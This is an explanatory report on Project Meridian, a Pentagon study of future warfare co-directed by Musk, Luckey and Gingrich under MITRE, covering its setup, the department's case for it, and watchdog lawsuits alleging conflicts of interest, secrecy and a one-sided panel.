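# Project Meridian, the Pentagon's 120-day study of future warfare led by Musk, Luckey and Gingrich

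## What Project Meridian is and how it is set up

Project Meridian is a 120-day study of future warfare that US Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered on 30 September 2026. Hegseth wants to know how war will change, which weapons and technologies American forces will need, and how the Department of Defense can start to develop them. Three outsiders direct the study: Elon Musk, who runs the rocket company SpaceX; Palmer Luckey, who co-founded the weapons maker Anduril; and Newt Gingrich, a former Speaker of the House of Representatives. MITRE, a non-profit company that does research for federal agencies, manages the work. The findings are due on 28 January 2027.

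The department has also used the title Department of War since September 2025, so Hegseth appears in its releases as Secretary of War. "The Pentagon", the name of its headquarters building, also refers to the department itself.

Most of the controversy about the study concerns its leaders. Within a week of the announcement, McQue and Bowman (2026), in *Elon Musk and Palmer Luckey's new Pentagon roles raise ethics worries*, raised the concern of a conflict of interest, where someone who advises or decides for the government could gain privately from the result. SpaceX and Anduril, they noted, could both profit from advice to buy autonomous weapons. The study's legal form is also disputed. The Federal Advisory Committee Act of 1972 (FACA) requires outside groups that advise the government to have a charter, a balanced membership, and open meetings and records. Three watchdog groups, Citizens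 for Responsibility and Ethics in Washington (CREW), Public Citizen, and the Project On Government Oversight (POGO), sued the department under that law on 2 November. Their *Complaint* (2026) quotes Hegseth's order at length and attaches it as an exhibit.

### The announcement at Quantico

Hegseth announced the study in his "State of the Force" address at Marine Corps Base Quantico in Virginia. He had spoken there once before, to generals, exactly a year earlier. This time the audience was more junior. According to *Hegseth Unveils Six Major Initiatives at Quantico Speech* (2026), a summary of the department's own release, he spoke to active-duty E-6s and O-3s, pay grades that in the Army correspond to staff sergeants and captains. (Some commentary has him addressing senior officers again, which seems to be a confusion with the 2025 speech.)

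Meridian was one of six initiatives in the address. The others were a planned Autonomous Warfare Command for unmanned and autonomous systems, new cadet corps at five universities, a programme to make bases more self-sufficient, a competition among the states to host a new base, and an Office of Religious Affairs.

Hegseth told the audience that Meridian's purpose was to "identify the domains that we must conquer, and capabilities we must master", and that it "is not about developing new strategies or new policies", according to Stanciuc (2026) in *Musk, Luckey and Gingrich get 120 days to map America’s future wars*. In military usage, a domain is an environment in which forces fight, such as land, sea, air, space or cyberspace. Hegseth also called the co-directors "three of our nation's best minds", according to Waldman (2026) in a hostile column, *“Project Meridian” is the stuff of satire*.

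He also promised that the group would focus on "discovering, developing and fielding" the weapons that the audience's children and grandchildren will need, according to *Musk returns to Trump world for Pentagon war study* (Demarest, 2026). A four-month study can recommend a weapon, but it can't develop or field one, which takes money, contracts and a branch of the armed forces that wants it. In the written order of the same day, Hegseth asked only for proposals.

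### The commissioning memo

That order is a four-paragraph memorandum to the department's leadership. Turse (2026), in *Pete Hegseth's Military of the Future*, found little in it beyond a decree that the United States must "dominate" in "new domains, new ways of fighting". This is fair given the memorandum's length but somewhat understates its contents, since Hegseth sets a task, lists fields of technology, gives instructions to his technology chief and the armed services, and fixes a date.

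The study group is to examine future battlefields, identify the weapons and technologies that troops will need to dominate there, and propose "actionable solutions" that the department can start developing, testing and fielding. CREW, Public Citizen and POGO quote Hegseth as writing that the goal is "overmatch for the 21st century and beyond", meaning clear superiority over any opponent. Edwards (2026), in *Hegseth Unveils Project Meridian & 5 Other DOW Initiatives*, describes an intermediate step in which the team looks for gaps in critical capabilities, things that US forces will need to do but cannot yet do well enough.

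Hegseth asks for both a list of projects that the department could begin next year and a forecast of warfare for the rest of the century. The list is a reasonable request for a four-month study. The forecast is a different kind of exercise, and the two could easily lead the group to different weapons, since a cheap drone that fills a gap in 2028 may be obsolete by 2040. Asking for both leaves the study group considerable freedom to decide what sort of report to write.

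He names five fields that he expects to change how wars are fought:

- artificial intelligence;
- autonomy, meaning machines that can carry out a task without a person steering each step;
- robotics;
- directed energy, meaning weapons such as lasers and high-power microwaves that damage a target with a beam;
- biotechnology.

The list is open-ended, since Hegseth adds "other critical high-tech areas". In its announcement, the department also promised that the study would cover every future domain of war, "from subterranean depths to the cislunar frontier", the region between the Earth and the Moon.

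Hegseth also wants the Joint Staff, which supports the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, and every branch of the armed forces to be ready to connect their own research on future warfare to the project. This could matter a great deal, because the services already run war games, laboratories and forecasting offices, and 120 days is too short to reproduce that work. But Stanciuc and Edwards both describe only a duty to be ready, so how much the services hand over will depend on what the study group asks for and how willing the services are to share it.

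Finally, the recommendations are meant to support the existing 2026 National Security Science and Technology Strategy. This fits Hegseth's remark at Quantico that he was not looking for new strategies. On paper, at least, the government has chosen its general direction, and Meridian is meant to identify which weapons to pursue and the first steps towards them.

### The chain of responsibility

Hegseth commissioned the study and will receive its results. In the memo, he tells Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering and the department's chief technology officer, to commission the project through a partner organisation, which he does not name. The department's release describes Michael's role as facilitating the work.

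The partner is MITRE. On 2 October, two days after the speech, MITRE announced that it had been commissioned to lead Project Meridian, and it named Musk, Luckey and Gingrich as co-directors. The Dispute Index's *Project Meridian lawsuit* (2026), a running summary of the case, reports that, according to the department, a research centre that MITRE operates will manage the study and write the final report.

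MITRE describes itself as a not-for-profit research and development organisation. It has headquarters in Bedford, Massachusetts, and McLean, Virginia, and manages several federally funded research and development centers, or FFRDCs. The Washington Times' *The Mitre Corporation* lists aviation, defence, health care, homeland security and cybersecurity among the fields the centers serve.

An FFRDC is a private body that works for the government under special rules. FFRDCs exist because some agencies need long-term technical advice that their own staff cannot provide and that they would hesitate to take from a company with products to sell. Federal procurement rules therefore give an FFRDC more access to sensitive government data and suppliers' confidential data than an ordinary contractor would get. In return, it must act objectively and independently in the public interest, stay free of organisational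 conflicts of interest, and disclose its affairs fully to its sponsoring agency.

This arrangement suits a study like Meridian because it gives the department a manager with access to classified work and no weapons to sell. MITRE also has experience in the field. The Office of the Under Secretary of War for Research and Engineering says on its page about MITRE that the company currently supports weapons testing, including through methods for evaluating AI-enabled systems and independent assessments that inform decisions about what to buy. Michael heads that office, so MITRE already works for the official who commissioned the study and is not independent of the Pentagon, even though it is independent of weapons makers.

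The least clear part of the setup is how MITRE relates to the co-directors. At Quantico, Hegseth presented Musk, Luckey and Gingrich as the leaders of the study, and the department called them co-directors in its release. But when NPR asked about conflicts of interest, a department spokesperson replied that MITRE is responsible for the analysis and recommendations and applies safeguards against such conflicts. These statements can all be true only if directing the study does not include deciding what it recommends.

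The watchdogs reject the second description. Scott Amey of POGO told Federal News Network's *Pentagon sued over its Project Meridian advisory committee* (2026) that the department was trying to pass the project off as "some kind of contractor-like service", which he says is not how the memo describes the work. The memo partly supports him. The groups quote Hegseth as writing in it of "top technologists, innovators, business leaders, policy makers, and national security experts", which sounds like a panel of advisers. But Hegseth also provided for a partner organisation from the start, so the department did not invent MITRE's role after the criticism began.

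The FFRDC rules offer real protection if MITRE's analysts reach their own conclusions after hearing from the co-directors. In that case, the study looks much like other research the department buys. But if the co-directors settle the conclusions and MITRE writes them up, the rules cover only the drafting. The department has not explained how MITRE and the co-directors would resolve a disagreement.

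### The co-directors and the other members

Elon Musk is chief executive of Tesla and of SpaceX, whose rockets launch much of the US government's national-security payload. Meridian is his first official role advising the Trump administration since he left DOGE, its cost-cutting project, and fell out publicly with the president in 2025. The two have since reconciled.

Palmer Luckey created the Oculus virtual-reality headset as a teenager and became a billionaire by selling the company to Facebook. He then co-founded Anduril, which supplies the Pentagon with jammers, interceptors, rocket motors and drones that fly alongside crewed aircraft.

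Newt Gingrich, 83, was the Republican Speaker of the House of Representatives in the 1990s. He has long been interested in futuristic technology and its dangers. He warned for years of an electromagnetic-pulse attack on the United States, and in his 2012 presidential campaign he promised a permanent American base on the Moon by the end of a second term.

The department says a team of academic, policy and industry experts supports the three. In Project On Government Oversight's *New Lawsuit Challenges Hegseth’s Illegal ‘Future of Warfare’ Committee* (2026), the plaintiffs say the panel has more than a dozen members besides the co-directors, and that these members have substantial financial interests in the outcome. A second release two weeks later, Project On Government Oversight's *Watchdogs Seek Ruling to Halt Pentagon Panel Stacked with Defense Industry Insiders* (2026), describes a group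 dominated by defence contractors, technology executives, investors and industry representatives. Both releases present one side of a lawsuit. They do not strictly contradict the department's description, since a panel can include academics and still have an industry majority.

The department did not tell NPR whether co-directors Musk and Luckey are contractors or special government employees, who are temporary federal officials subject to most federal ethics law. SpaceX's artificial-intelligence business and Anduril did not answer NPR's questions about possible conflicts of interest.

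### Meetings, deadline and final report

The study group started at once. Demarest reported on 30 September that its leaders expected to hold their first meeting that day, and The Dispute Index confirms that they did. The department posted a photograph of the meeting on X. The study group had met at least twice by 2 November, when the three groups sued.

The public knows very little about what happened in the panel's meetings. On 17 November the Project On Government Oversight complained that the panel had met behind closed doors and released no records of its activities, deliberations or recommendations. The night before, the plaintiffs had asked the court to halt the work and order the department to preserve the records. The study was then 47 days into its 120. The department's announcement did not say how much the study would cost, so outsiders cannot tell how much analysis MITRE can afford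 to do in that time.

The findings and recommendations must reach Hegseth's office by 28 January 2027, 120 days after the speech. The department has promised an unclassified public report and a classified annex. Some secrecy is hard to avoid, since a frank list of what American forces cannot yet do would help an opponent. But the annex is also the natural place for the most specific advice, such as which system to buy and how soon, and the department decides what to classify. The public report may therefore show which technologies the study favours but not which purchases it recommends.

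## The department's case for asking technology founders to plan for future wars

Hegseth's main reason for the study is that American innovators, technologists and senior leaders are an advantage that "our adversaries do not have". Demarest reported that he made this case at Quantico, where he said these "big thinkers and doers" would forecast solutions to tomorrow's conflicts. The department's release adds that if deterrence fails, troops must go into the next war with a technological lead "secured through today's foresight, resolve, and preparation", according to IANS's *Elon Musk to co-lead Pentagon study on future of warfare* (2026).

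Pieced together from a year of speeches, orders and releases, the full argument runs roughly like this:

1. War is changing faster than the Pentagon can plan for it.
2. The technology behind the change comes increasingly from private companies.
3. The people who build that technology can best see where it is going.
4. A short deadline keeps the study from drifting.
5. The study only makes recommendations, so officials still decide.

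There is good evidence for the first two claims. The case for putting founders in charge depends on the third, which has much less evidence.

### Whether planning has fallen behind

Hegseth wrote in the commissioning memo that rapid advances in the five named fields, together with new domains and ways of fighting, would significantly alter future battlefields, according to Business Standard's *What Project Meridian, led by Musk and Palmer Luckey, means* (2026). The Department of War (2026) had already forecast in its January AI strategy memorandum that AI would redefine military affairs "over the next decade".

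Hegseth was already complaining about slow planning in November 2025, when he used a speech at the National War College to cancel the Joint Capabilities Integration and Development System, the process for approving the armed services' requirements for new weapons. He said it took 300 days just to approve the documents, according to Wichita Liberty's *Pentagon Transformation*, an AI-assisted summary of the speech.

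People outside the administration share the concern. According to the Reagan Foundation's *NSIB 2026 Panel Summaries* (2026), Senator Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat, said warfare is evolving so quickly that it is hard to keep up. The Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP) is a think tank founded by the former Google chief Eric Schmidt. Before Meridian existed, SCSP's *Memorandum for President Trump on the Defense Transition* argued that the department had no dedicated body to prepare the military for the future.

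The war with Iran, seven months old when Hegseth spoke, is probably better evidence than any of these statements. Hegseth declared victory within weeks. But The New York Times' *‘No beardos, No weirdos, No wimps’* (2026) reports that Iran has kept its missile and drone capability and has fought better as the war went on, while US forces have depleted their munitions. A military that had planned well for this kind of war would presumably have bought more munitions.

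The problem is real, but it is less clear that a new study is the remedy. Hegseth had already replaced the 300-day process with three new decision forums ten months before he announced Meridian, and slow approval is a different problem from poor foresight. The think tank proposed a permanent command for joint warfare and innovation, which could keep revising its forecasts, whereas Meridian ends after four months. Senator Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican who spoke alongside Gallego, said that the government had only partly implemented many recommendations from a 2020 congressional task force on the future of defence. If that is typical, the department has more trouble carrying out recommendations than finding new ideas.

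The faster war changes, the sooner any forecast goes out of date. Rapid change is a good reason to look ahead often and to buy weapons that are easy to modify, but it makes a single forecast for the rest of the century harder to trust.

### What the founders know

The shift towards private technology is clearest in AI. GenAI.mil, the department's website for giving staff access to advanced AI models, opened with a version of Google's Gemini. Hegseth then announced that Grok, from Musk's company xAI, would join it, and thanked Musk by name, as Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development* recounts. In January 2026 he also spoke at SpaceX's Texas site, where Musk welcomed the audience, according to the Department of War's *Remarks by Secretary of War Pete Hegseth at SpaceX*. Military launch has also shifted towards private technology and relies on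 SpaceX.

The claim holds better for some of Meridian's five fields than for others. AI, robotics and biotechnology all have huge civilian markets, though neither Musk nor Luckey is known for drug development or biomanufacturing. In directed energy, industry uses lasers to cut metal, but few civilian customers want a beam that can destroy a drone in flight, so government laboratories and established arms makers hold much of the expertise.

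Another reason Luckey's company, Anduril, is an awkward example is that it sells mainly to governments. It develops products with investors' money and then offers them for sale, while older contractors often wait for the government to pay for development. That is a good argument for asking Luckey how to buy weapons faster, but it has little to do with civilian technology overtaking military technology.

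Builders have some advantages as forecasters. An engineer who has run a production line knows which parts are scarce, what a design will cost at scale and which problems only look hard. Military planners often lack that knowledge, and a study without it could easily recommend weapons that nobody can make in quantity. Musk also has a record of backing technologies that established companies doubted, most notably reusable rockets.

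His record on dates is much worse. In October 2016 Musk said a Tesla would drive itself from Los Angeles to New York by the end of 2017, and Tesla missed that date by years. This matters for Meridian because Hegseth wants to know what the department can start developing soon. If an adviser correctly predicts where a technology is heading but expects it five years too early, the armed forces could retire a weapon before its replacement works.

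Besides technology, a forecast of future wars has to cover how China or Iran will respond, how troops will use a weapon when they are tired and under fire, and which wars a president is likely to fight. Building rockets or headsets gives a person no special insight into those three questions. The department's best answer is that the founders can draw on the supporting experts and the armed services' own research.

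That answer is reasonable, but it weakens the case for having the founders direct the study. If soldiers, historians and intelligence analysts supply much of what the study needs, Musk and Luckey could share their expertise as witnesses. Hegseth's high opinion of the two men explains why he would want their advice, but it doesn't justify letting them decide which questions to ask.

In July 2026 MITRE's chief executive, Mark Peters, called for the US science and technology system to reorganise around specific national problems, as Edwards (2026) reported in *Mark Peters on Realigning S&T Orgs With National Missions*. Peters was not speaking about Meridian, but his principle could help the study, whose official order of work also starts with the problem, moving from battlefields to gaps to technologies. The danger is that the founders in charge will start with the technologies they already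 make and look for battlefields to suit them.

### The deadline and the limits of advice

Meridian's 120-day limit fits Hegseth's preference for speed. In his 2025 address at Quantico he asked for "more AI in everything" and "more speed", according to DefenseScoop. When he announced the department's AI strategy, he gave the services 30 days to submit catalogues of their data. One project in that strategy, Open Arsenal, aims at "turning intel into weapons in hours not years", which Breaking Defense suggests may mean updating weapons' software rapidly.

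Deadlines have advantages in a bureaucracy, where a study without one tends to add members, topics and requests for more data, and may report after the official who wanted it has left. Hegseth is likely to still be in office when a four-month study ends, so he can be held to its results.

The drawback is that four months leaves little time for anyone to change their mind. A serious war game takes weeks to design, and a field trial of a new weapon usually takes longer. The panel will therefore rely heavily on existing research and its members' existing opinions, so its conclusions will depend more on who the initial members are than a longer study's would.

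The department can reply that the panel decides nothing. Hegseth asked only for proposals, and any purchase still needs officials to approve it and Congress to pay for it. This is true, and it answers the crudest version of the criticism, in which Musk and Luckey simply award themselves contracts. (Whether a group that only advises must follow the law on advisory committees is a separate dispute.)

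But it is hard to argue both that the study will secure America's lead for the century and that its conclusions bind nobody. If Hegseth intends to act on the advice, the people who write it have influence even without a vote. Protection against that influence depends on officials who are willing to reject a recommendation, and Hegseth and Michael already agree with much of what the founders are likely to propose. Michael wrote in an earlier plan that the department must become an "AI-First" organisation, according to the University of Arizona's *War Department Refocuses AI Hypersonics and Directed Energy Major Strategy Overhaul*. That plan also covered directed energy and biomanufacturing, which are also on Meridian's list in slightly different form.

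Hegseth also announced an Autonomous Warfare Command alongside Meridian. It would be the military's twelfth combatant command, according to *Hegseth plans 'Autonomous Warfare Command'* (Peniston, 2026), and Edwards reports that it will have its own budget and authority to buy equipment. Meridian can still recommend which autonomous weapons to develop, but Hegseth did not wait for its advice before deciding to give autonomy its own command.

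### What the co-directors think about future war

The public case for Meridian has come mostly from the department. Demarest, IANS and The New York Times all quote Hegseth or his department on the study, but none quotes a co-director. The three co-directors have talked about future war for years, though, so the views they bring to the study are known.

Luckey's main worry is that the United States has too few weapons. In an April 2025 TED talk, *The AI Arsenal That Could Stop World War III*, he described a surprise Chinese invasion of Taiwan in which American forces run out. He proposes building autonomous systems in very large numbers, with designs simple enough for ordinary factories and software that lets one person direct many machines. He has also said that the United States should stop acting as the world's police and become its gun store, meaning that it should arm allies so they can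 defend themselves.

Musk has focused on aircraft. At an Air Force Association symposium in February 2020, he told Air Force officers that the fighter jet era had passed and that autonomous drones would replace the jets. He called this dangerous but inevitable. On X in November 2024, he mocked the people still building crewed fighters like Lockheed Martin's F-35, the Pentagon's most expensive weapons programme.

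Gingrich's criticism of Pentagon spending dates to the 1980s, when he belonged to the Military Reform Caucus, a bipartisan group in Congress that accused the Pentagon of buying weapons too complex and expensive to field in useful numbers. He later called himself a "cheap hawk", meaning that he wants a strong military but distrusts how it spends money. He has also promoted space development since his 1984 book *Window of Opportunity*. He has more experience advising on defence than his colleagues. Business Standard notes that he sat on the Defense Policy Board, which advises the secretary, during Trump's first term.

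| Co-director | Main concern | Preferred direction |
|---|---|---|
| Luckey | Running out of weapons in a long war | Cheap autonomous systems in large numbers |
| Musk | Crewed aircraft that drones can defeat | Drones in place of fighter jets |
| Gingrich | Wasteful buying and neglected threats | Military reform, space, protection against electromagnetic pulse |

The three men disagree on some important points. Musk's view implies that the Air Force should stop buying crewed fighters, but Luckey's company, Anduril, builds drones to fly beside them, which make most sense if the fighters stay. Musk also signed a 2015 open letter calling for a ban on offensive autonomous weapons beyond meaningful human control, while Luckey thinks democracies should be the first to build autonomous weapons. Gingrich has long campaigned about electromagnetic pulse, which poses a problem for both Musk and Luckey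 because a burst that destroys electronics would threaten a force made of cheap drones, and shielding every drone would raise the price.

Still, all three think the Pentagon buys too few weapons at too high a price, and they expect new technology to fix this. None is known for defending large crewed ships and aircraft, or for doubting how much autonomy will change war. Many serving officers hold some version of those views, which may turn out to be wrong, but a study of future war should answer them. The supporting experts could raise the objections, but the directors would have to listen.

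### More competition for the older contractors

Michael has another reason to involve people like Musk and Luckey. Demarest recalls that in December 2025, Michael told reporters in a discussion of the industrial base that he would like to see "five more Andurils and Palantirs and SpaceXs" flourish. Palantir makes data-analysis software that the military and intelligence agencies use.

A long run of mergers has reduced the number of major aerospace and defence contractors from 51 in the 1990s to five, according to the department's 2022 report on competition. With so few bidders, the government has little power to refuse high prices or late deliveries. New companies could change that if they invest their own money and are willing to sell at a fixed price.

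SpaceX is the best evidence that this can work. In 2014 it sued the Air Force for the right to compete for military launches, almost all of which then went to a joint venture of Boeing and Lockheed Martin. The Air Force certified SpaceX's Falcon 9 rocket the next year, and the government gained a second, cheaper supplier.

The same history supports the objection that recent entrants have become large incumbents. In April 2025 the Space Force assigned SpaceX 28 of 54 planned launches, more than its two rivals combined. Competition helps a company in that position when it wants to enter a market but hurts it in the market it leads, so its chief executive is an unreliable guide to where the Pentagon should look for new suppliers.

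The objection is weaker against Anduril. Its 2024 revenue was about $1 billion, compared with roughly $71 billion for Lockheed Martin, so it is still the challenger in most of its markets. But a small company can also gain from a requirement written around its own product, and that requirement would then shut out the next start-up.

Michael's wording is the closest the department has come to an answer. He asked for five *more* such companies, treating SpaceX and Anduril as models. Meridian could serve that aim by recommending open contests, or common technical standards that let many suppliers' machines work together. If it recommends systems that only one or two companies can supply, it will undermine the competition Michael says he wants.

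## The watchdogs' case that the panel is conflicted, closed and one-sided

CREW, Public Citizen and POGO, the three groups suing the department, make three charges against the way it set up Meridian. Their press releases tend to run them together:

- self-interest: contractors are helping to write the list of what the government should buy;
- secrecy: the panel has no public charter, holds no open meetings and releases no records;
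- one-sidedness: nobody on the panel is there to question the weapons, their cost or their effect on civilians.

Each charge could be true without the others. For example, a panel of contractors could have conflicts of interest even if it broadcast every session.

CREW, Public Citizen and POGO explain in the complaint that they all had relevant interests before Meridian existed. POGO began in 1981 as the Project on Military Procurement and exposed the Pentagon's $436 hammers and $7,600 coffee makers. Public Citizen does research and advocacy on the risks of AI weapons, and CREW uses advisory committee records in its research. The three groups know the subject well, but they came to Meridian with firm views.

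### Contractors and the shopping list

The watchdog groups say 19 of the panel's 21 members work in the private sector, in a passage quoted by Federal News Network. Besides Musk and Luckey, the members include Safra Catz, executive vice chair of Oracle's board; Rick Smith, chief executive of Axon, which makes Tasers; and Bob Smith, a board member at the defence contractor Parsons. The groups say "many" of the 19 have a significant stake in the outcome, though a private-sector job alone does not give a member one. They count more than a dozen such members, and adding Musk and Luckey would bring the total to at least 15 of the 21.

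People who sell a product tend to recommend it, even if they don't mean to favour themselves. Rob Weissman, co-president of Public Citizen, predicts in a release from the Project On Government Oversight (POGO) that the panel's members will recommend "much more Pentagon spending on the hyper-risky weapons they manufacture". Taxpayers would then pay for the wrong weapons, and troops would have to fight with them. Isabel Munilla, POGO's interim executive director, says the industry's influence has already led to billions of dollars in spending on systems that "overpromise and underdeliver".

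The groups also say that members have a reason to stay in the department's "good graces", because their companies want to keep receiving its money. This would bias the advice towards whatever Hegseth already wants, which may differ from what a company most wants to sell. A study of gaps in American capabilities needs people willing to tell Hegseth if one of his own decisions caused a gap, and a supplier risks more by doing so than a tenured professor does.

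Former defence officials and government contracting experts told Turse that Meridian and the Autonomous Warfare Command both invite runaway spending, waste and fraud. One former official asked how Hegseth's Pentagon could plan for future wars "when they didn't plan for the current one", meaning the war with Iran. But some of the sharpest remarks, including a forecast of a financial "fiasco", were about the command, which will have its own budget. Meridian is a study and cannot buy anything, so those remarks are weak evidence about it.

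Concern in Congress about Musk's double role predates Meridian. In a report on Musk's 130 days in government, the office of Senator Elizabeth Warren, a Massachusetts Democrat, called DOGE's attempts to change Pentagon contracts "a clear conflict of interest" because SpaceX had earned billions of dollars from such contracts. The comparison is imperfect because DOGE was intervening in existing contracts, while Meridian's members can only recommend future purchases.

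The self-interest charge fully holds only if members' companies sell the kind of thing the panel recommends, the members rather than MITRE's analysts shape the conclusions, and officials act on those conclusions. The first condition is very likely to be met, since Hegseth's list of technologies covers much of what Anduril makes. People outside the project don't know how much control MITRE has.

The best reply is that people with the relevant expertise often have a financial interest too. Someone who knows what it takes to build 10,000 drones a year has usually built drones, and probably still owns shares in the company that makes them. Without such people, the panel would have to rely on academics who may never have run a factory, or on retired officers, some of whom advise contractors. Even criticism of Musk's conflicts has come from people with stakes of their own. Reid Hoffman, a venture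 capitalist who had co-founded an AI company, wrote that Musk's ownership of xAI created a "serious conflict of interest" over federal AI policy (Fortune, 2024).

A financial interest also doesn't make advice insincere. Luckey presumably started a company to build autonomous weapons because he already believed in them, so he might give the same advice even if he sold his shares.

This is a good reason to include contractors, but a weaker reason to give them most of the seats. Rival companies can check each other's claims about whose drone works best, but they are unlikely to argue that the department needs fewer drones.

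### How advice alone can favour a supplier

The panel decides nothing, but the critics think the charge of self-interest still holds because its advice has great commercial value. Donald Sherman, CREW's president, says in the Project On Government Oversight's release that the panel can "secretly advise" the department to give "a ton of money" to the contractors behind it. Weissman accuses Hegseth of delegating strategic decisions about buying weapons to the companies that sell them. That overstates the panel's power, but advice could still help a supplier in several ways.

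One way the panel's advice could favour a company is through requirements, the written statements of what a weapon must do. If the panel recommends drones that fly in groups of 50 under one operator, and officials copy that number into a requirement, a company whose software already handles 50 gets a head start without any member naming a product. A rival with a cheaper system that handles 20 cannot bid, even if 20 would have been enough. To prevent this kind of advantage, federal contracting rules generally bar a company from supplying a system if it wrote the complete specifications. Meridian's advice will probably be much less detailed than a specification, so a company could gain a similar advantage without triggering that restriction.

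Members also learn what worries the department months before it invites bids. They can hire engineers, order scarce parts or buy a smaller company while competitors are still guessing what the department will want. The public report should narrow this gap in January, but start-ups without security-cleared staff will not be able to read the classified annex.

Finally, the study could lend authority to one type of product. If it recommends the kind of drone a company is urging Congress to buy, the company can cite an official study rather than rely only on its own sales pitch, and officials can cite it to defend the budget request.

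That authority could outlast Hegseth. *Pentagon Pete’s New Project Slammed as Brazen Self-Dealing* (Forster, 2026) reports that he is trying to persuade Trump to keep him in the job while he faces impeachment efforts in Congress. A successor could ignore the report, but any branch of the armed forces that liked its conclusions would have reason to keep citing them.

Most of this depends on the department taking the panel's advice. Another former official told Turse that inertia and institutional roadblocks would hamper both of Hegseth's initiatives. If so, the recommendations may change little. Members would still gain early knowledge by attending, though it is worth less if the department never buys anything.

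### Closed meetings and missing records

The panel met on 30 September and 1 October. According to Federal News Network, the groups say the department barred the public from taking part and gave no written justification for closing the meetings. They also say it published no notice of the panel's creation in the Federal Register, the government's official journal. Forster describes a further allegation that the department failed to consult the General Services Administration, which oversees federal advisory committees, on whether the panel served the public interest.

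Without records of the meetings, outsiders cannot connect a recommendation to the person who argued for it. If the January report favours laser weapons, readers will not know whether a member with money in lasers proposed them, whether anyone objected, or what MITRE's analysts thought. Munilla says people "should not have to guess" how weapons manufacturers are influencing decisions about war.

The groups also see no indication that the project is keeping records of its work. This doesn't prove that no records exist, but it matters for the timing of their complaint, because a court order next spring to publish minutes would achieve very little if nobody is taking them.

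The facts are less disputed for the charge that the panel is closed than for the other two. The department has not opened the meetings, and by mid-November it had not released any records. Whether it broke the law depends on whether Meridian counts as an advisory committee, which the court must decide. Even if the department wins, the critics' underlying worry would remain, since a lawful panel can still be too closed for the public to trust.

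The department's best reply is that discussing American weaknesses openly would help China. Members may also speak more frankly in private.

These are good reasons to close some sessions, but they do not explain the missing charter and notice, neither of which has to reveal a military weakness. The advisory-committee law also allows an agency to close a meeting if it explains why in writing. The Defense Science Board, a panel of outside experts on military technology, held classified sessions under that law for decades.

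The secrecy also weakens the department's answer to the charge of self-interest. Its spokesperson says MITRE protects the analysis from conflicts of interest, but without records outsiders can't check this. Minutes showing that MITRE's analysts had rejected a co-director's proposal would be much better evidence.

### No seat for a sceptic

In their complaint, CREW, Public Citizen and POGO say the panel includes "no countervailing voices" to weigh the public risks and costs of relying on AI and other new technologies in war. As Forster reports, the groups say the members without a financial stake "do not provide fair balance", and they point to Gingrich, a former Republican leader and close Trump ally whose wife Trump appointed as an ambassador last year.

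This charge is about viewpoints, so it would still apply if every member sold their shares. For example, a retired general with no investments might never ask whether an autonomous weapon can distinguish soldiers from civilians.

The groups want someone to ask that kind of question. Public Citizen studies the civilian casualties that AI weapons might cause, the threat of an arms race, and whether people overestimate high-tech systems such as Golden Dome, the planned missile shield. POGO can draw on William Hartung, who has written three books on defence contracting. In late October, POGO wrote to Hegseth and Michael to ask for a seat on the panel. Its general counsel, Scott Amey, told Federal News Network that the group never got a response.

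The alleged harm is that the panel will compare autonomous weapons with one another without considering whether some are worth buying at all. The groups note in the complaint that the study's subject relates to how the department spends its $1.5 trillion budget. Weissman argues in the Project On Government Oversight's first release that more spending on AI weapons would "starve funding for domestic and human needs".

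The charge holds only if the panel lacks sceptics, and the groups may have overlooked some. They have judged only the announced members, but the department says academic and policy experts are supporting the co-directors. The groups may also underrate Gingrich, whose years in the Military Reform Caucus could make him a useful critic of cost, though he isn't known for raising the danger to civilians.

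Changing the panel's members might also matter less than the groups expect. Hegseth put AI and autonomy on its list, so a panel with no contractors would still have to look for ways to use them.

A defender of the study could reply that a group choosing which weapons to build is the wrong place to debate whether to build them. Congress controls the budget, and Hegseth said Meridian would not produce new policies. A member who opposed AI weapons in general might slow down a four-month project.

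This is a fair answer to Weissman's point about domestic spending, which no weapons study could settle. It is a weaker answer to practical doubts, such as whether a drone still works when an enemy jams its signals, or how often it hits the wrong target. The answers to those questions help determine whether a weapon is worth buying, so they belong in the study, and a member whose job is to press for them would help.

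### What the critics would accept

The groups' proposals would interrupt the study without ending it. Amey told Federal News Network that ideally the project would slow down and comply with the law. POGO also wants the department to add independent members to the panel who represent the public interest. In their November motion, the groups asked the court to cancel Hegseth's memo, stop the department from relying on the panel's recommendations, and halt the panel's activities "unless and until" it complies with the advisory-committee law.

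Meridian could in theory restart with a charter, public notice of its meetings and a broader membership, but recruiting members and giving notice would use up much of the time left before the 28 January deadline. Hegseth set that deadline, so he could extend it. If he refused, a temporary halt might end the study.

The remedy would also address some charges better than others. Publishing records would directly address the secrecy. Adding enough new members could make the panel less one-sided, but a single POGO representative among 22 members could ask awkward questions and still might not change the majority's conclusions.

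Neither step would remove anyone's financial stake. To do that, the department would have to keep members away from recommendations that could benefit their companies, or appoint directors with nothing to sell. POGO's request for a seat suggests it could accept some contractors on the panel if other members could challenge them and the public could read what they said. One observer took a similar view of DOGE in 2024, telling Fortune it was "okay" for people with known conflicts to advise the government if they followed the transparency rules.

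## The objection to the study's aims: autonomous weapons and war near the Moon

Some critics think the main problem with the study is its assignment. Hegseth asks how the United States can "dominate" future battlefields, but not which weapons it should limit, how people will keep control of them, or how rivals will respond. The assignment would stay the same even if the department did everything the watchdogs want: published minutes, added independent members and replaced Musk and Luckey with people who own no defence shares.

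The memo's wording mostly supports this objection. Published accounts of it describe no task that concerns limits or human control. The memo does partly cover rivals, since any study of a future battlefield has to consider what the enemy will do there. But it doesn't clearly cover how a rival government might react in peacetime when it learns what the Pentagon is planning.

Critics of autonomous weapons have mostly focused on the planned Autonomous Warfare Command. The criticism about space addresses Meridian directly and comes from Zohaib Altaf's *Project Meridian could reshape lunar bases before cislunar weapons arrive* (2026).

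### Oversight of autonomous weapons

Gabe Murphy is a policy analyst at Taxpayers for Common Sense, which campaigns against wasteful federal spending. He told Turse that the new command's purpose is to "cut out the oversight that autonomous systems so desperately need" by sending untested weapons into combat. Murphy attributed this to "Secretary Hegseth's own admission", which stretches what Hegseth said. In the speech, Hegseth complained that war is changing faster than "the processes to support it", which is a call for faster processes rather than none. But he also suggested testing weapons on battlefields whenever feasible. Murphy has good reason to worry about that, because tests are usually meant to find faults before anyone's life depends on the weapon.

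The former defence officials in Turse's article add little to this charge, since none of their remarks concerned human control. Murphy was criticising the command, which should exist by October 2027, eight months after Meridian reports. But the command would be an obvious customer for any autonomous weapon the panel recommends.

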